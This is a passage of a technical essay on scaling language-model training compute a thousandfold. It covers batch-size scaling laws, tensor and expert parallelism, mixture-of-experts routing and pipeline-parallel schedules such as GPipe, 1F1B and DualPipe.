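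The optimum is also hard to locate precisely because the loss changes so little around it. Schaipp estimates that batch sizes within a roughly fourfold range waste at most 5% of compute. When Schaipp fitted the optimal batch directly to Li and colleagues' data, the exponent was 0.58 with all the runs and 0.47 without those on the most data. This sensitivity makes it risky to extrapolate far beyond those runs. Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the effect of data stopped at about 24 billion tokens, and a run with a thousand times today's compute would use more than 20,000 times as many.

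The best-supported estimate is still that the critical batch size grows with about the square root of the amount of training data, because two groups found this independently. Some developers already use it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes runs on up to 152 billion tokens whose batch sizes come from Zhang and colleagues' formula, 22.91 × data^0.47, reduced by at least 20% for safety.

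### A thousand times the compute

If "a thousand times larger" means a thousand times the compute, the Chinchilla split makes the model and the training data each about 32 times larger. The number of training steps is the amount of data divided by the batch size, so the run takes more steps if the batch size grows less than 32-fold.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 18 trillion tokens, with Llama 3's batch of 16 million tokens, needs 1.1 million steps. If the run lasts 90 days, each step can take 6.8 seconds. The table shows what happens at 10²⁹ FLOP if the batch grows from 16 million tokens as each law predicts. It includes a fit by Shuai and colleagues, quoted in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026), in which the batch grows as compute^0.102.

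| Source of the law | Batch grows as | Larger batch | More steps | Time per step over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuai and colleagues (optimal) | compute^0.102 | 2.0× | 16× | 0.4 s |
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (critical) | compute^(1/6) | 3.2× | 10× | 0.7 s |
| Zhang and colleagues (critical) | data^0.47 | 5.1× | 6.2× | 1.1 s |
| Bergsma and colleagues (critical) | data^0.5 | 5.6× | 5.6× | 1.2 s |
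| Schaipp (optimal) | data^0.57 | 7.1× | 4.5× | 1.5 s |
| Bi and colleagues (optimal) | compute^0.327 | 9.6× | 3.3× | 2.1 s |

The run has to fit 10 times as many sequential steps into the same 90 days under the 1/6 law, or about 3 times as many under DeepSeek's law. Each step also has to pass through a model 32 times larger. If the plateau in the OLMo measurements persisted, the batch wouldn't grow at all, and each step would have to finish in about 0.2 seconds.

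The predicted batch size depends as much on the starting point as on the exponent. Taken literally, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a batch of 39 million tokens at 10²⁶ FLOP and 200 million at 10²⁹; the larger batch would allow 2.7 seconds per step. DeepSeek's formula gives 93 million and 890 million. No published experiment has tested either formula anywhere near these scales.

With a larger batch, developers can also split each copy of the model across fewer chips. At 8,000 tokens per copy, the threefold larger batch of the 1/6 law would be enough for about 6,300 copies, each running on about 5,000 of the 32 million H100-equivalents. DeepSeek's law would allow 19,000 copies on about 1,700 chips each, compared with 128 chips per copy for Llama 3.

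If "a thousand times larger" refers to active parameters, the growth in critical batch size depends on how much the data grows. If the data also grows a thousandfold, then under Zhang and colleagues' law the batch grows 26-fold and the number of steps 39-fold. If the data is held fixed, the weak dependence on model size that they report would allow a batch less than twice as large, so a bigger model by itself offers hardly any more room for data parallelism.

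All these estimates assume that the training text is never repeated. A developer without enough good text for a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would have to repeat some of it. Min trained models repeatedly on the same 1 billion tokens and found that much smaller batches worked best. The best batch size for a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 262,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's law gives 1.2 million for the same compute. Small batches probably do better because their noise keeps the model from memorizing the text. Min tried to get the same benefit from large batches, for instance by adding structured noise to the gradients, but found no clear or consistent improvement.

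Small batches require many steps, and Min extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens could take more than 20 years to get close to its lowest loss. A deadline makes larger batches more attractive, but in Min's experiments a smaller batch on fewer chips sometimes still reached a lower loss in the same time. Adding chips to a run that repeats its data may therefore help less than the laws for new text predict.

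### Growing the batch during training

Because the critical batch size is small at first and then rises, a developer can start with a small batch and enlarge it later. Merrill and colleagues tested this with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. They began with 1,024 documents per batch, doubled the batch after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion, and multiplied the learning rate by √2 each time. After 658 billion tokens in total, the model had a slightly lower loss than one trained with 1,024 documents per batch throughout (2.543 against 2.549) and had taken 43% fewer steps.

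A third model trained with batches of 4,096 documents from the start and took 75% fewer steps. Its loss was 2.551, so on this evidence starting with too large a batch makes the loss only slightly worse. In a set of question-answering tests, the small-batch model was best at predicting the correct answers and the model with the fixed large batch was worst.

Zhou and colleagues raised the batch size from 2 million to 6 million tokens in stages and got a lower training loss than with a fixed batch size of 4 million. That result is weak evidence about training speed. If each stage covered 125 billion tokens, their schedule took about 12% more steps than the fixed batch size.

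The best way to use the chips also changes with the batch size. With a small batch, it can be faster to have fewer copies of the model and spread each over more chips, while a larger batch favors more copies. *COPUS* (Sakip, Fuadi et al., 2026) describes a system that estimates the noise scale during training and adjusts both the batch and the layout. On up to 32 chips, it reached a target loss 3.9% to 8.0% sooner on average than the fastest alternative. The gain is useful but small compared with a three- to tenfold increase in steps, and a batch schedule can't raise the limit that applies late in training, when the batch is already large.

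### Changing the optimizer or the model

A different optimizer might raise the limit. In the derivation above, even a perfect gradient allows only a limited step, because the loss surface curves more sharply in some directions than in others. Second-order methods use estimates of that curvature to take shorter steps in the sharp directions and longer ones elsewhere. Gradient noise then becomes the main obstacle again, and a larger batch can reduce it.

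Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that full second-order methods will become practical for the largest runs. Calculating all the curvature is normally intractable, so developers have to approximate it or update it rarely. The curvature estimates can also be close to zero or negative, which makes training unstable without further safeguards. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that solving these problems could greatly increase critical batch sizes.

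Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes a similar approach but needs less computation. It adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. According to Schaipp, the company Essential AI showed in 2025 that Muon allows larger batches than the usual optimizer, but nobody has yet refitted Schaipp's law for it. The exponents in the table may therefore not hold for runs that use Muon.

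*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) provides a similar hint. It studies training with the weights constrained to a hypersphere. In runs on 10.4 billion tokens, increasing the batch from 256,000 to 2 million tokens changed the best loss by at most 0.004. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical size of about 1.2 million tokens for that much data. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to the optimizer alone.

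Sparsity, the use of only a few experts per token, could help for another reason. If a layer has 32 experts and each token uses one, an average expert processes 1/32 of the batch. Its gradient is therefore noisier than a dense layer's, so it might benefit from a larger batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph raise this possibility but say nobody knows how large the effect is. Its size affects how large a training run can become before the network limits it.

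Developers can also train a smaller model on more data, because more data raises the critical batch size. In Bergsma and colleagues' experiments with large batches, models of 266 million parameters trained on 80 tokens per parameter needed less compute and less estimated time than models of 610 million trained on 20. The time estimate assumes that a model half the size finishes each step in half the time. If developers can spread a larger model over more chips so that each step takes no longer, training time depends only on the number of steps, and the larger model can finish sooner.

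At 10²⁹ FLOP, moving from 20 tokens per parameter to DeepSeek-V3's 400 would shrink the model to less than a quarter of the size and require 4.5 times as much data. Under Zhang and colleagues' law, the batch could double, but training would still take 2.2 times as many steps.

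## Tensor and expert parallelism within a layer

When a batch is too small to give every chip its own share of the text, several chips have to work on the same text at once. Full sharding doesn't allow this, because every chip still applies each layer's complete matrices to its own share. With tensor parallelism, each chip keeps its part of every matrix, applies that part to the same text, and exchanges activations with the others. With expert parallelism, each chip keeps whole experts, and the chips send each token to its assigned experts.

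### Splitting a feed-forward block

Each layer of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, has an attention block, which combines information across tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The classic feed-forward block multiplies a token's vector x by a wide matrix A, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix B to return the vector to its original width.

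Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, split A by columns and B by rows. Take a token x = (1, 2), a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and these matrices:

```
A =   3   1   0   2         B =  2  5
     -1  -2   1   1              4  1
                                 1  0
                                 0  1
```

One chip would compute xA = (1, −3, 2, 4), replace the −3 with zero, and multiply by B to get (4, 9). Two chips can each do half the work.

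| | Chip 1 | Chip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of A | Columns 1 and 2 | Columns 3 and 4 |
| Product with x | (1, −3) | (2, 4) |
| After the nonlinear function | (1, 0) | (2, 4) |
| Part of B | Rows 1 and 2 | Rows 3 and 4 |
| Partial output | (2, 5) | (2, 4) |

The partial outputs add up to (4, 9). That addition, an all-reduce, is the only communication in the forward pass.

Splitting A by rows would require another all-reduce in the middle of the block, because the chips would have to add their results before applying the nonlinear function. Chip 1 would multiply the 1 in x by the first row and get (3, 1, 0, 2), while chip 2 would multiply the 2 by the second row and get (−2, −4, 2, 2). These add up to the correct (1, −3, 2, 4), which the nonlinear function turns into (1, 0, 2, 4). If each chip applied the function before adding, the result would be (3, 1, 2, 4).

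In the backward pass, both chips start with the same gradient for the block's output, and each can compute the gradients for its own rows of B and columns of A. The gradient passed back to the previous block is again a sum of one part from each chip, so it requires a second all-reduce.

Attention is just as easy to split, because its many heads compare tokens independently of one another. Each chip takes some of the heads, and the chips sum their results after multiplying by the output matrix. A full layer therefore needs four all-reduces, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

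Shoeybi and colleagues trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters, too large to fit on one chip, by splitting each copy over eight chips and using 512 chips in total. Each chip kept 76% of the speed that a single chip reached on a model of 1.2 billion parameters.

### Traffic that the next block has to wait for

Suppose a token's vector has d numbers, the model's width, and the wide matrix expands it to f numbers, the inner width. The block then has 2df parameters and needs 12df FLOP per token over both passes. N chips divide this arithmetic among themselves, but each all-reduce still brings every chip almost two words for each of the d numbers. Two all-reduces make 8d bytes in 16-bit arithmetic, so

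FLOP per byte received ≈ 1.5 × f/N

With tensor parallelism, doubling the number of chips halves the arithmetic on each chip but leaves its communication traffic almost unchanged. Both grow in proportion to the number of tokens, so a larger batch doesn't improve the ratio of arithmetic to traffic, whereas with data parallelism it does.

Llama 3's largest model has a width of 16,384. If a block has that width and an inner width four times as large, its traffic between eight H100s takes 57% as long as its arithmetic over a 50-gigabyte-per-second link, and under 6% as long over a link ten times as fast. These figures assume that each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

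This traffic is also hard to overlap with computation. Chips can combine gradients while the backward pass continues, but the next block can't start on a token until it has the token's summed vector. Chips can split the text into two halves and compute on one while they exchange results for the other, although each multiplication then covers fewer tokens. Llama 3's largest model has 126 layers, so each portion of text requires 504 all-reduces in sequence.

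Engineers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside a scale-up domain. *Model Parallelism on Distributed Infrastructure* (2024), a literature review, reports a rule of thumb from later work on Megatron, which is to use tensor parallelism across at most as many chips as one server holds and to divide the model by layers beyond that.

### Splitting the matrices in both directions

A different split would make better use of a larger fast domain, if one were available. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph analyze a split in which chips form a grid and each holds a rectangular block of the matrix, cut along both its width and its inner width. To multiply by A, a chip needs only the slice of x that matches its block. It computes partial results for a slice of the output, and the chips in the same row of the grid add theirs together. The nonlinear function now has to wait for an all-reduce, but each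 all-reduce covers only a slice.

A chip's traffic depends on the side lengths of its block, while its arithmetic depends on the block's area. Quadrupling the number of chips halves the side of a square block and quarters its area. Per-chip traffic is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the number of chips. It is about 8√(df/N) words per token for each feed-forward block, compared with about 4d under Megatron's scheme.

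The table applies their formulas to the same block as before, assuming that links of 500 gigabytes per second join all the chips.

| Chips | Words per token, one-way split | Words per token, two-way split | Traffic time ÷ arithmetic time, one-way | Traffic time ÷ arithmetic time, two-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.5d | 3.5d | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 3.9d | 1.7d | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 256 | 4.0d | 0.9d | 2.1 | 0.5 |
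| 1,024 | 4.0d | 0.5d | 8.3 | 1.0 |

At eight chips the two schemes produce the same amount of traffic, which helps explain why the simpler one has lasted. At 1,024 chips, the two-way split cuts the traffic to an eighth, but the traffic still takes as long as the arithmetic. The fast links in an NVL72 rack also connect only 72 chips.

Data parallelism can be analyzed the same way, because it splits a matrix multiplication along its third dimension, the tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that, for a given number of chips, total traffic is lowest when each chip's piece is a cube, with equal numbers of tokens, inputs and outputs. Splitting along several dimensions moves less data than splitting very finely along one.

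*Dive into Big Model Training* (2022), an overview of training methods, describes another two-way scheme that also saves memory. In Megatron's scheme, every chip holds complete activations. In this one, each chip on a two-by-two grid stores a quarter of the activations and a quarter of the weights. First, the chips in each row share one block of activations, the chips in each column share one block of weights, and every chip multiplies the pair it receives. The chips then repeat this with the remaining blocks, and each adds its two products.

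### Keeping the arithmetic units busy

Splitting a matrix also makes each chip's work less efficient because it lowers arithmetic intensity, the amount of arithmetic a chip does for each byte it moves. A chip has to fetch numbers from its memory before it can multiply them, and it can multiply much faster than it can fetch.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ multiply-adds per second in 8-bit arithmetic (a multiply-add is 2 FLOP), but its memory delivers only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second. To stay busy, it needs about 299 multiply-adds for every byte. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes MKN multiply-adds and moves at least MK + KN + MN bytes: two matrices to read and one to write. Dividing the bytes by the multiply-adds gives the condition

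1/M + 1/N + 1/K ≤ 1/299

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate a minimum side of about 896 for square matrices. Switching from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic halves the chip's speed and doubles the bytes per number, so the minimum stays the same.

In training, the three dimensions are the number of tokens a chip processes at once and the two sides of its piece of the weight matrix. In the example with 1,024 chips and a two-way split, each chip holds a 1,024 by 1,024 piece and needs about 720 tokens at a time to reach full speed. With 256 tokens, memory would limit it to 57% of its peak rate, even if communication over the network took no time.

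Experts are much smaller than the feed-forward blocks of a dense model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open 2026 model with 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active, has experts with an inner width of 3,072 (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). By the same condition, a chip holding a whole expert needs about 350 tokens for it. If eight chips split the expert by its inner width, each holds a strip 384 wide, and they need nearly 1,700 tokens. Developers of mixture-of-experts models therefore tend not to split experts.

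### Sending tokens to experts

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the experts take the place of the single feed-forward block. NVIDIA (2026), in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, describes the forward pass in four stages:

1. Route: a small matrix turns each token's vector into one score per expert, and the token goes to the experts with the highest scores.
2. Dispatch: the chips sort their tokens by expert and send them to the chips that hold those experts.
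3. Compute: each chip runs its own experts on the tokens it has received.
4. Combine: the chips send the results back, and the token's original chip adds them, weighted by the scores.

Dispatching and combining each use an all-to-all exchange, in which every chip sends a different message to every other chip. If a chip starts with T tokens of width d and each token visits K experts spread evenly over N chips, it sends about

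T × K × d × (N − 1)/N

numbers in each exchange. As with an all-reduce, this levels off as N grows, and it doesn't depend on the total number of experts. It does grow with K. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tokens have a width of 7,168 and visit six of 384 experts in each layer. The chips send each number as one byte on the way out and two on the way back. That makes 129 kilobytes per token per layer, or almost 8 megabytes over the forward pass through all 61 layers.

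Splitting the experts across chips gives each expert enough work. If every chip ran all 384 experts on its own 4,096 tokens, an average expert would process only 64 tokens at a time, and memory bandwidth would limit the chip to about a fifth of its peak rate. If 64 chips hold six experts each and pool their tokens, an average expert gets 4,096 tokens, more than enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

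The network keeps up only if each exchange finishes while the chips compute. *DeepSeek-V4* derives the condition for this. Processing a token in one expert takes 6 FLOP times the model width times the expert's inner width, because these experts have three matrices. It also moves 3 bytes for each number in the token's vector. The model width cancels out, so the ratio of computation to communication is twice the inner width, or 6,144 FLOP per byte. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need a link of about 65 gigabytes per second, more than the 50 it usually has between servers.

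NVIDIA warns that unoptimized all-to-all traffic can take up to 60% of training time in models like DeepSeek-V3. The DeepSeek team reports that in its newer models, communication takes less time than computation within a layer, so software can hide it. Its software divides the experts into waves and sends the tokens for one wave while the chips compute the previous one. The published speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times over strong alternatives come from inference, so they are only indirect evidence about training.

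Small experts are inefficient even when their traffic is hidden behind computation. NVIDIA found that matrix multiplications take about 70% of execution time in the dense Llama 3 405B but under half in DeepSeek-V3. Sorting and routing tokens, launching many small operations and waiting for overloaded experts add to the remaining time. *Piper* (2026), which trained several published architectures at full size, found that models with larger experts used the chips more efficiently than those with many small ones.

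### How far tokens travel

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) recount in *Agora* that DeepSeek-V3 used 64-way expert parallelism and no tensor parallelism. Each layer had 256 experts, so each chip held four of them. DeepSeek trained the model on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links inside the server, and Avraham and colleagues attribute the decision not to use tensor parallelism partly to those links.

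The slower links also led DeepSeek to limit how many servers each token could be sent to. A token that needs several experts in one server crosses the network between servers only once, because the chips inside can pass it along. DeepSeek-V3 sent each token to eight experts, and the 64 chips occupied eight servers. Eight experts chosen at random would be spread over about 5.3 servers on average, but DeepSeek allowed at most four. The limit reduced traffic but sometimes kept a token from reaching its highest-scoring experts.

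DeepSeek-V4's developers removed this limit and redesigned the parallel layout to keep training efficient. Other developers have reduced the distance by using fewer chips per group. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, with only 16-way expert parallelism, according to the engineer's notes *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025). The layout can also influence the model itself. The South Korean developers of A.X K2 chose 256 experts partly because the number divides evenly among chips, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). These examples come from developers who publish details, but Avesani and colleagues note that technical reports often leave out the parallel layout and the network.

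Attention layers have no experts, so their best layout differs from that of the expert layers, but older software required each expert-parallel group to fit inside a data-parallel group. With 256 chips arranged for eight-way data parallelism, four-way tensor parallelism, two-way splitting of the text and four groups of layers, an expert-parallel group could span at most eight chips. NVIDIA's software lets the same chips form different groups for the two kinds of layer, which raises the limit to 64 without changing the attention layout.

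### Uneven loads

Each token goes to experts based on its scores, and nothing in the basic method spreads tokens evenly across experts. If one chip in a group of 64 receives twice the average number of tokens, the other 63 wait for it and the layer takes about twice as long. The overloaded chip may also run out of memory.

Most developers push the router to spread tokens evenly across experts during training. DeepSeek-V4 adjusts a bias on each expert's score to make overloaded experts less likely to be chosen, and adds a small penalty for extreme imbalance within a single text. A penalty that is too strong could interfere with learning which expert suits which token, and some steps are still uneven even when the load is balanced on average.

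Moonshot AI took another approach for Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from July 2026. The company's *MoonEP* software reads the router's choices and copies busy experts to less loaded chips before the computation starts. Every chip then processes exactly the same number of tokens, however uneven the choices are. In the backward pass, the chips send the gradients from the temporary copies back to the experts' home chips. The copying adds traffic, but only a few experts need to be copied.

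The trade publication Open Source For You (2026) partly credits this software for a 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) instead attributes the gain to the model's architecture, data and training recipe, so the gain is weak evidence of how much time balanced loads save.

### Splitting a long text

Context parallelism splits a single text among chips. It is useful when a text is too long for its activations to fit on one chip, or when a batch contains fewer texts than there are chips. Each chip takes a stretch of consecutive tokens and runs the feed-forward blocks on them independently.

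When a text is split across chips, a token may need information from tokens on other chips. In every attention layer, the chips therefore exchange keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to find and pass on information. Data parallelism needs no such exchange, because its chips process unrelated texts. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe splitting a text as data parallelism with some additional communication for attention.

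Context parallelism lets a developer cut a batch into pieces smaller than one text, but it doesn't add tokens to the batch. Chips that share a text still hold the same weights and have to combine their gradients at the end of each training step, so each chip still needs enough tokens to keep it computing while the gradients are transferred.

DeepSeek-V4 trains on texts of up to a million tokens, and its attention layers reduce the data exchanged between chips by compressing the keys and values. Some layers merge every four entries into one, and others merge every 128. Because a group of entries may straddle two chips, each chip first sends its last few uncompressed entries to the next one. Each chip then compresses its own part and gathers the results from all the chips. For a million tokens, that is about 250,000 entries in the layers that merge every four and fewer than 8,000 in those that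 merge every 128. Training starts with texts of 4,000 tokens and moves to longer ones in stages, so much of a run may need little or no context parallelism.

### Which kinds of growth leave more room

If "a thousand times larger" means a thousand times the compute, Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data makes the model about 32 times larger. With the same proportions, it would be about 3.2 times wider and have 3.2 times as many layers. Megatron's scheme could then use 3.2 times as many chips as before at the same ratio of traffic to arithmetic. The two-way split could use ten times as many as before, because the number of chips it can use grows with the area of the matrices.

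Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest, as a guideline, that training runs into problems if compute grows faster than width × inner width × batch size. When compute grows a thousandfold, Zhang and colleagues' law for the critical batch size implies that the batch grows about fivefold, so this product grows about 50-fold. The remaining factor of 20 in compute comes from 3.2 times as many layers and 6.2 times as many steps, which all have to run in order.

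Making the model wider without adding layers would remove part of that factor. All of the 32-fold growth would go into the matrices, making them 5.6 times as wide, and only the part of the factor due to additional steps would remain. But Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say it isn't clear how far developers can trade depth for width before the model learns less from the same compute.

If "a thousand times larger" refers to total parameters, adding experts helps because developers can spread them over more chips. It doesn't improve the ratio of arithmetic to traffic, which depends on the width of each expert, and it leaves each expert with a smaller share of the batch. At its largest batch of 94.4 million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gives an average expert about 1.5 million tokens per step. With a thousand times as many experts, each would get about 1,500. Efficient arithmetic needs about 350, so this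 would be enough, but only if a single copy of the model processes the whole batch at once.

Developers have recently added experts and layers rather than width. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 896 experts and 93 layers, compared with 384 experts and 61 layers in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both models have a width of 7,168, and their experts have an inner width of 3,072.

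## Pipeline parallelism across layers

Developers can also divide a model by depth. In pipeline parallelism, one chip holds the first few layers, another holds the next few, and so on. Each set of layers is called a stage, and several chips can share a stage by splitting its layers with tensor parallelism. A stage runs its layers on some text and sends the activations to the next stage. In the backward pass, each stage sends gradients to the previous one.

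Pipelining sends far less data than splitting individual layers (tensor parallelism). For every token, a stage receives one vector in the forward pass and another of the same size in the backward pass. According to the formulas in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021), eight-way tensor parallelism sends each chip the equivalent of seven vectors per token for every layer. For a stage of eight layers, that is 56 vectors, compared with two for the pipeline. Pipeline traffic can therefore cross the slower network between servers or racks.

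The disadvantage is that chips must wait for one another. If the whole batch moved through four stages in one piece, only one stage would work at any moment, and every chip would be idle three quarters of the time.

### Microbatches and the bubble

*GPipe* (Huang, Cheng et al., 2019) reduced the waiting by splitting the batch into microbatches. As soon as a stage finishes one microbatch, it passes the output to the next stage and starts on another. The chips add up the gradients from all the microbatches and update the parameters once, at the end, so the result is the same as for an undivided batch.

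The diagram below shows the forward pass with four stages and eight microbatches. Each column is the time a stage needs for one microbatch, and the dots are idle time.

```
Time      1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11
Stage 1   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  .  .  .
Stage 2   .  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  .  .
Stage 3   .  .  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  .
Stage 4   .  .  .  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
```

Every stage works for eight of the 11 time slots and waits for three. The backward pass is the mirror image, starting at stage 4. Its slots are about twice as long, but the proportions are the same, so each chip is idle for 3/11 of the step, or 27%. In general, with p stages and m microbatches, the last stage waits p − 1 slots for its first microbatch and then works for m slots:

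idle share = (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m)

Engineers call this idle time the pipeline bubble. Some sources, including Narayanan and colleagues, give its size as (p − 1)/m, which is the ratio of idle time to working time instead of total time.

| Stages | 8 microbatches | 32 microbatches | 128 microbatches | 512 microbatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27% | 9% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 16 | 65% | 32% | 10% | 3% |
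| 64 | 89% | 66% | 33% | 11% |

Huang and colleagues called the bubble negligible once there are at least four times as many microbatches as stages. That is generous, since the formula still gives a bubble of 18% for eight stages and 32 microbatches. Their measurements support the claim that pipelining works over slow links. On GPUs without fast connections, a 24-layer model trained 3.3 times as fast with eight stages as with two, close to the limit of 3.4 times set by the bubble alone.

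### Saving memory

GPipe finishes all the forward passes before it starts any backward pass, so each stage has to keep activations for every microbatch. To save memory, GPipe stores only the activations at stage boundaries and recomputes the rest later. Recomputation took as much as 23% of the step time. With this method, 128 TPU cores could hold a model of 83.9 billion parameters, about 300 times as large as one core could train without GPipe.

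The one-forward-one-backward schedule, or 1F1B, starts each backward pass as early as possible. The last stage runs the backward pass for microbatch 1 immediately after its forward pass. Each earlier stage starts its backward passes when gradients reach it, then alternates between forward and backward passes. The bubble stays the same, but no stage holds activations for more than p microbatches, where p is the number of stages. With 64 stages and 512 microbatches, each stage stores activations for at most 64 microbatches instead of 512.

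PipeDream, the system that introduced this alternation, also let new batches enter before the previous update had finished. This removes the bubble, but as Amer and colleagues explain, the chips have to keep several versions of the parameters so that each microbatch uses the same version in both passes. Most developers of language models instead empty the pipeline at every step, according to *BSIPipe* (2026).

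### Interleaving the stages

Narayanan and colleagues shortened the bubble by giving each chip several separate pieces of the model. In a 16-layer model on four chips, for example, the first chip can hold layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of layers 1 to 4. Each piece takes half as long, so the next chip gets its first work sooner. With v pieces per chip, the idle share falls to (p − 1)/(p − 1 + vm), which is 3/19, or 16%, for two pieces in the example above. This requires v times as many messages between chips.

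Interleaving raised throughput by up to about 10% on a 175-billion-parameter model running on 96 A100s (Nvidia's generation before the H100). The advantage shrank with larger batches, because the bubble without interleaving was already smaller and the extra messages grew with the amount of text. Narayanan and colleagues also ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s, with 64 stages of eight chips each, and reported 52% of peak speed, counting recomputed forward passes as useful work. Without those passes, utilization was about 39%.

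The formulas assume that all stages take equally long. They rarely do, because the first and last stages also convert between tokens and vectors. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) reports that uneven stages can push the bubble in current schedules up to 30% on eight GPUs.

### Postponing the weight gradients

In the backward pass, the previous stage needs only the gradient of a layer's input to proceed. The optimizer doesn't need the weight gradients until the end of the step. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) splits the two calculations so that chips can send the input gradient on at once and calculate weight gradients when they would otherwise be idle.

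If the forward pass, the input gradient and the weight gradient each take one unit of time, each chip in the example with four stages and eight microbatches does 24 units of work. Under 1F1B, each chip is also idle for nine units. One zero-bubble schedule cuts the idle time to three units, or 11% of the step, without increasing peak memory. Another removes it by starting more forward passes early, but needs almost twice the activation memory and at least 2p − 1 microbatches.

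The second schedule also requires the first stages to begin the next step while the last stages are still finishing this one. Normally, all stages first compute a few shared values, such as the overall size of the gradient, to limit unusually large updates. Qi and colleagues instead have each stage update using partial information, check the update afterwards, and undo it in the rare cases where it was wrong. The loss matched that of 1F1B bit for bit.

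They tested models of 1.5 to 28.3 billion parameters on up to 32 A100s. The table shows the largest, with 32 stages.

| Schedule | Samples per second per chip, 96 microbatches | Samples per second per chip, 256 microbatches | Memory per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | 0.76 | 0.88 | 43 GB |
| Interleaved | 0.82 | 0.90 | 58 GB |
| Zero-bubble, same memory limit as 1F1B | 0.87 | 0.96 | 44 GB |
| Zero-bubble, double the activation limit | 0.99 | 1.00 | 74 GB |

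The fastest schedule beat 1F1B by 30% with 96 microbatches but by only 14% with 256, because 1F1B then had less idle time to remove. A later variant gives each chip two pieces of the model, arranged so that the first chip holds both the first and last layers. In a separate test on the same model, this variant was 23% faster than 1F1B and used nearly the same memory.

Postponing work has other drawbacks. RoundPipe's developers point out that it conflicts with recomputing activations, so large models can need prohibitive amounts of memory. It also makes the software harder to get right, because chips no longer release saved data in a simple order. *Explicit State and Resource Contracts for Low-Precision Pipeline Parallel Training* (2026) describes a fault in a system called GraphPP in which some operations could use shared data before earlier ones had finished. The fault silently corrupted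 the parameters while the loss still looked plausible.

### DualPipe and newer schedules

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips with 16 pipeline stages. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), sending tokens to experts on other servers took about as long as the computation itself. DeepSeek's schedule, DualPipe, therefore pairs the forward pass of one microbatch with the backward pass of another on the same chip. While the chip computes for one, the network moves tokens for the other. Microbatches enter from both ends of the pipeline, so the chips need two copies of the parameters. DeepSeek considered the extra memory acceptable because the experts were split across 64 chips.

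DeepSeek also lists a smaller bubble as an advantage, but most of the benefit probably comes from hiding the expert traffic. If communication took no time and each of the three kinds of calculation took one unit, DeepSeek's formulas would give 45 units of idle time for 1F1B, 15 for the memory-saving zero-bubble schedule and 14 for DualPipe. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that feeding the pipeline from both ends turned out to be unnecessary. Cutting the schedule in half avoids the second copy of the parameters.

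With so little idle time left, newer work looks at costs that the bubble formula leaves out. *A Tabular Schedule Abstraction for Communication-Aware Evaluation of Pipeline-Parallel LLM Training* (2026) warns that a schedule with a smaller bubble can still be slower if it needs more memory or if the chips have to wait for messages. A microbatch normally contains at least one whole text, so longer texts leave fewer microbatches in a batch of the same size. BSIPipe addresses this by dividing individual texts as well as the batch.

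### Competing for the same batch

Data parallelism and pipeline parallelism both divide the batch. Suppose a batch has 2,048 texts, about as many as Llama 3's, and each microbatch is one text. With 16 copies of the model, each copy gets 128 microbatches, and a 16-stage pipeline running 1F1B is idle 10% of the time. With 128 copies, each gets only 16 microbatches, and the pipeline is idle 48% of the time.

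Better schedules relax the limit. To keep idle time near 10%, 1F1B needs about nine microbatches per stage, which limits the number of copies times the number of stages to about 230. Qi and colleagues found that three microbatches per stage are typically enough for their schedules, which raises the limit to about 680. Interleaving can work with one if each chip holds eight pieces of the model, which raises it to about 2,048. Tensor and expert parallelism can spread each stage of each copy over several chips, but for a given schedule, only a larger batch raises the limit.

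If "a thousand times larger" means a thousand times the compute, the batch and this ceiling both grow about fivefold under Zhang and colleagues' law for the critical batch size. But finishing in the same time takes a thousand times as many chips of the same kind.

*MegaScale* (2024), which describes ByteDance's training system, reports that tripling the batch from 256 to 768 texts kept the pipeline full for longer and raised utilization by 3 percentage points. Smaller microbatches would also give the pipeline more pieces, but a chip has to read its weights from memory again for each one. In Qi and colleagues' tests, going from one text per microbatch to two sped up training of the models with 14.6 and 28.3 billion parameters by 6% to 10%.

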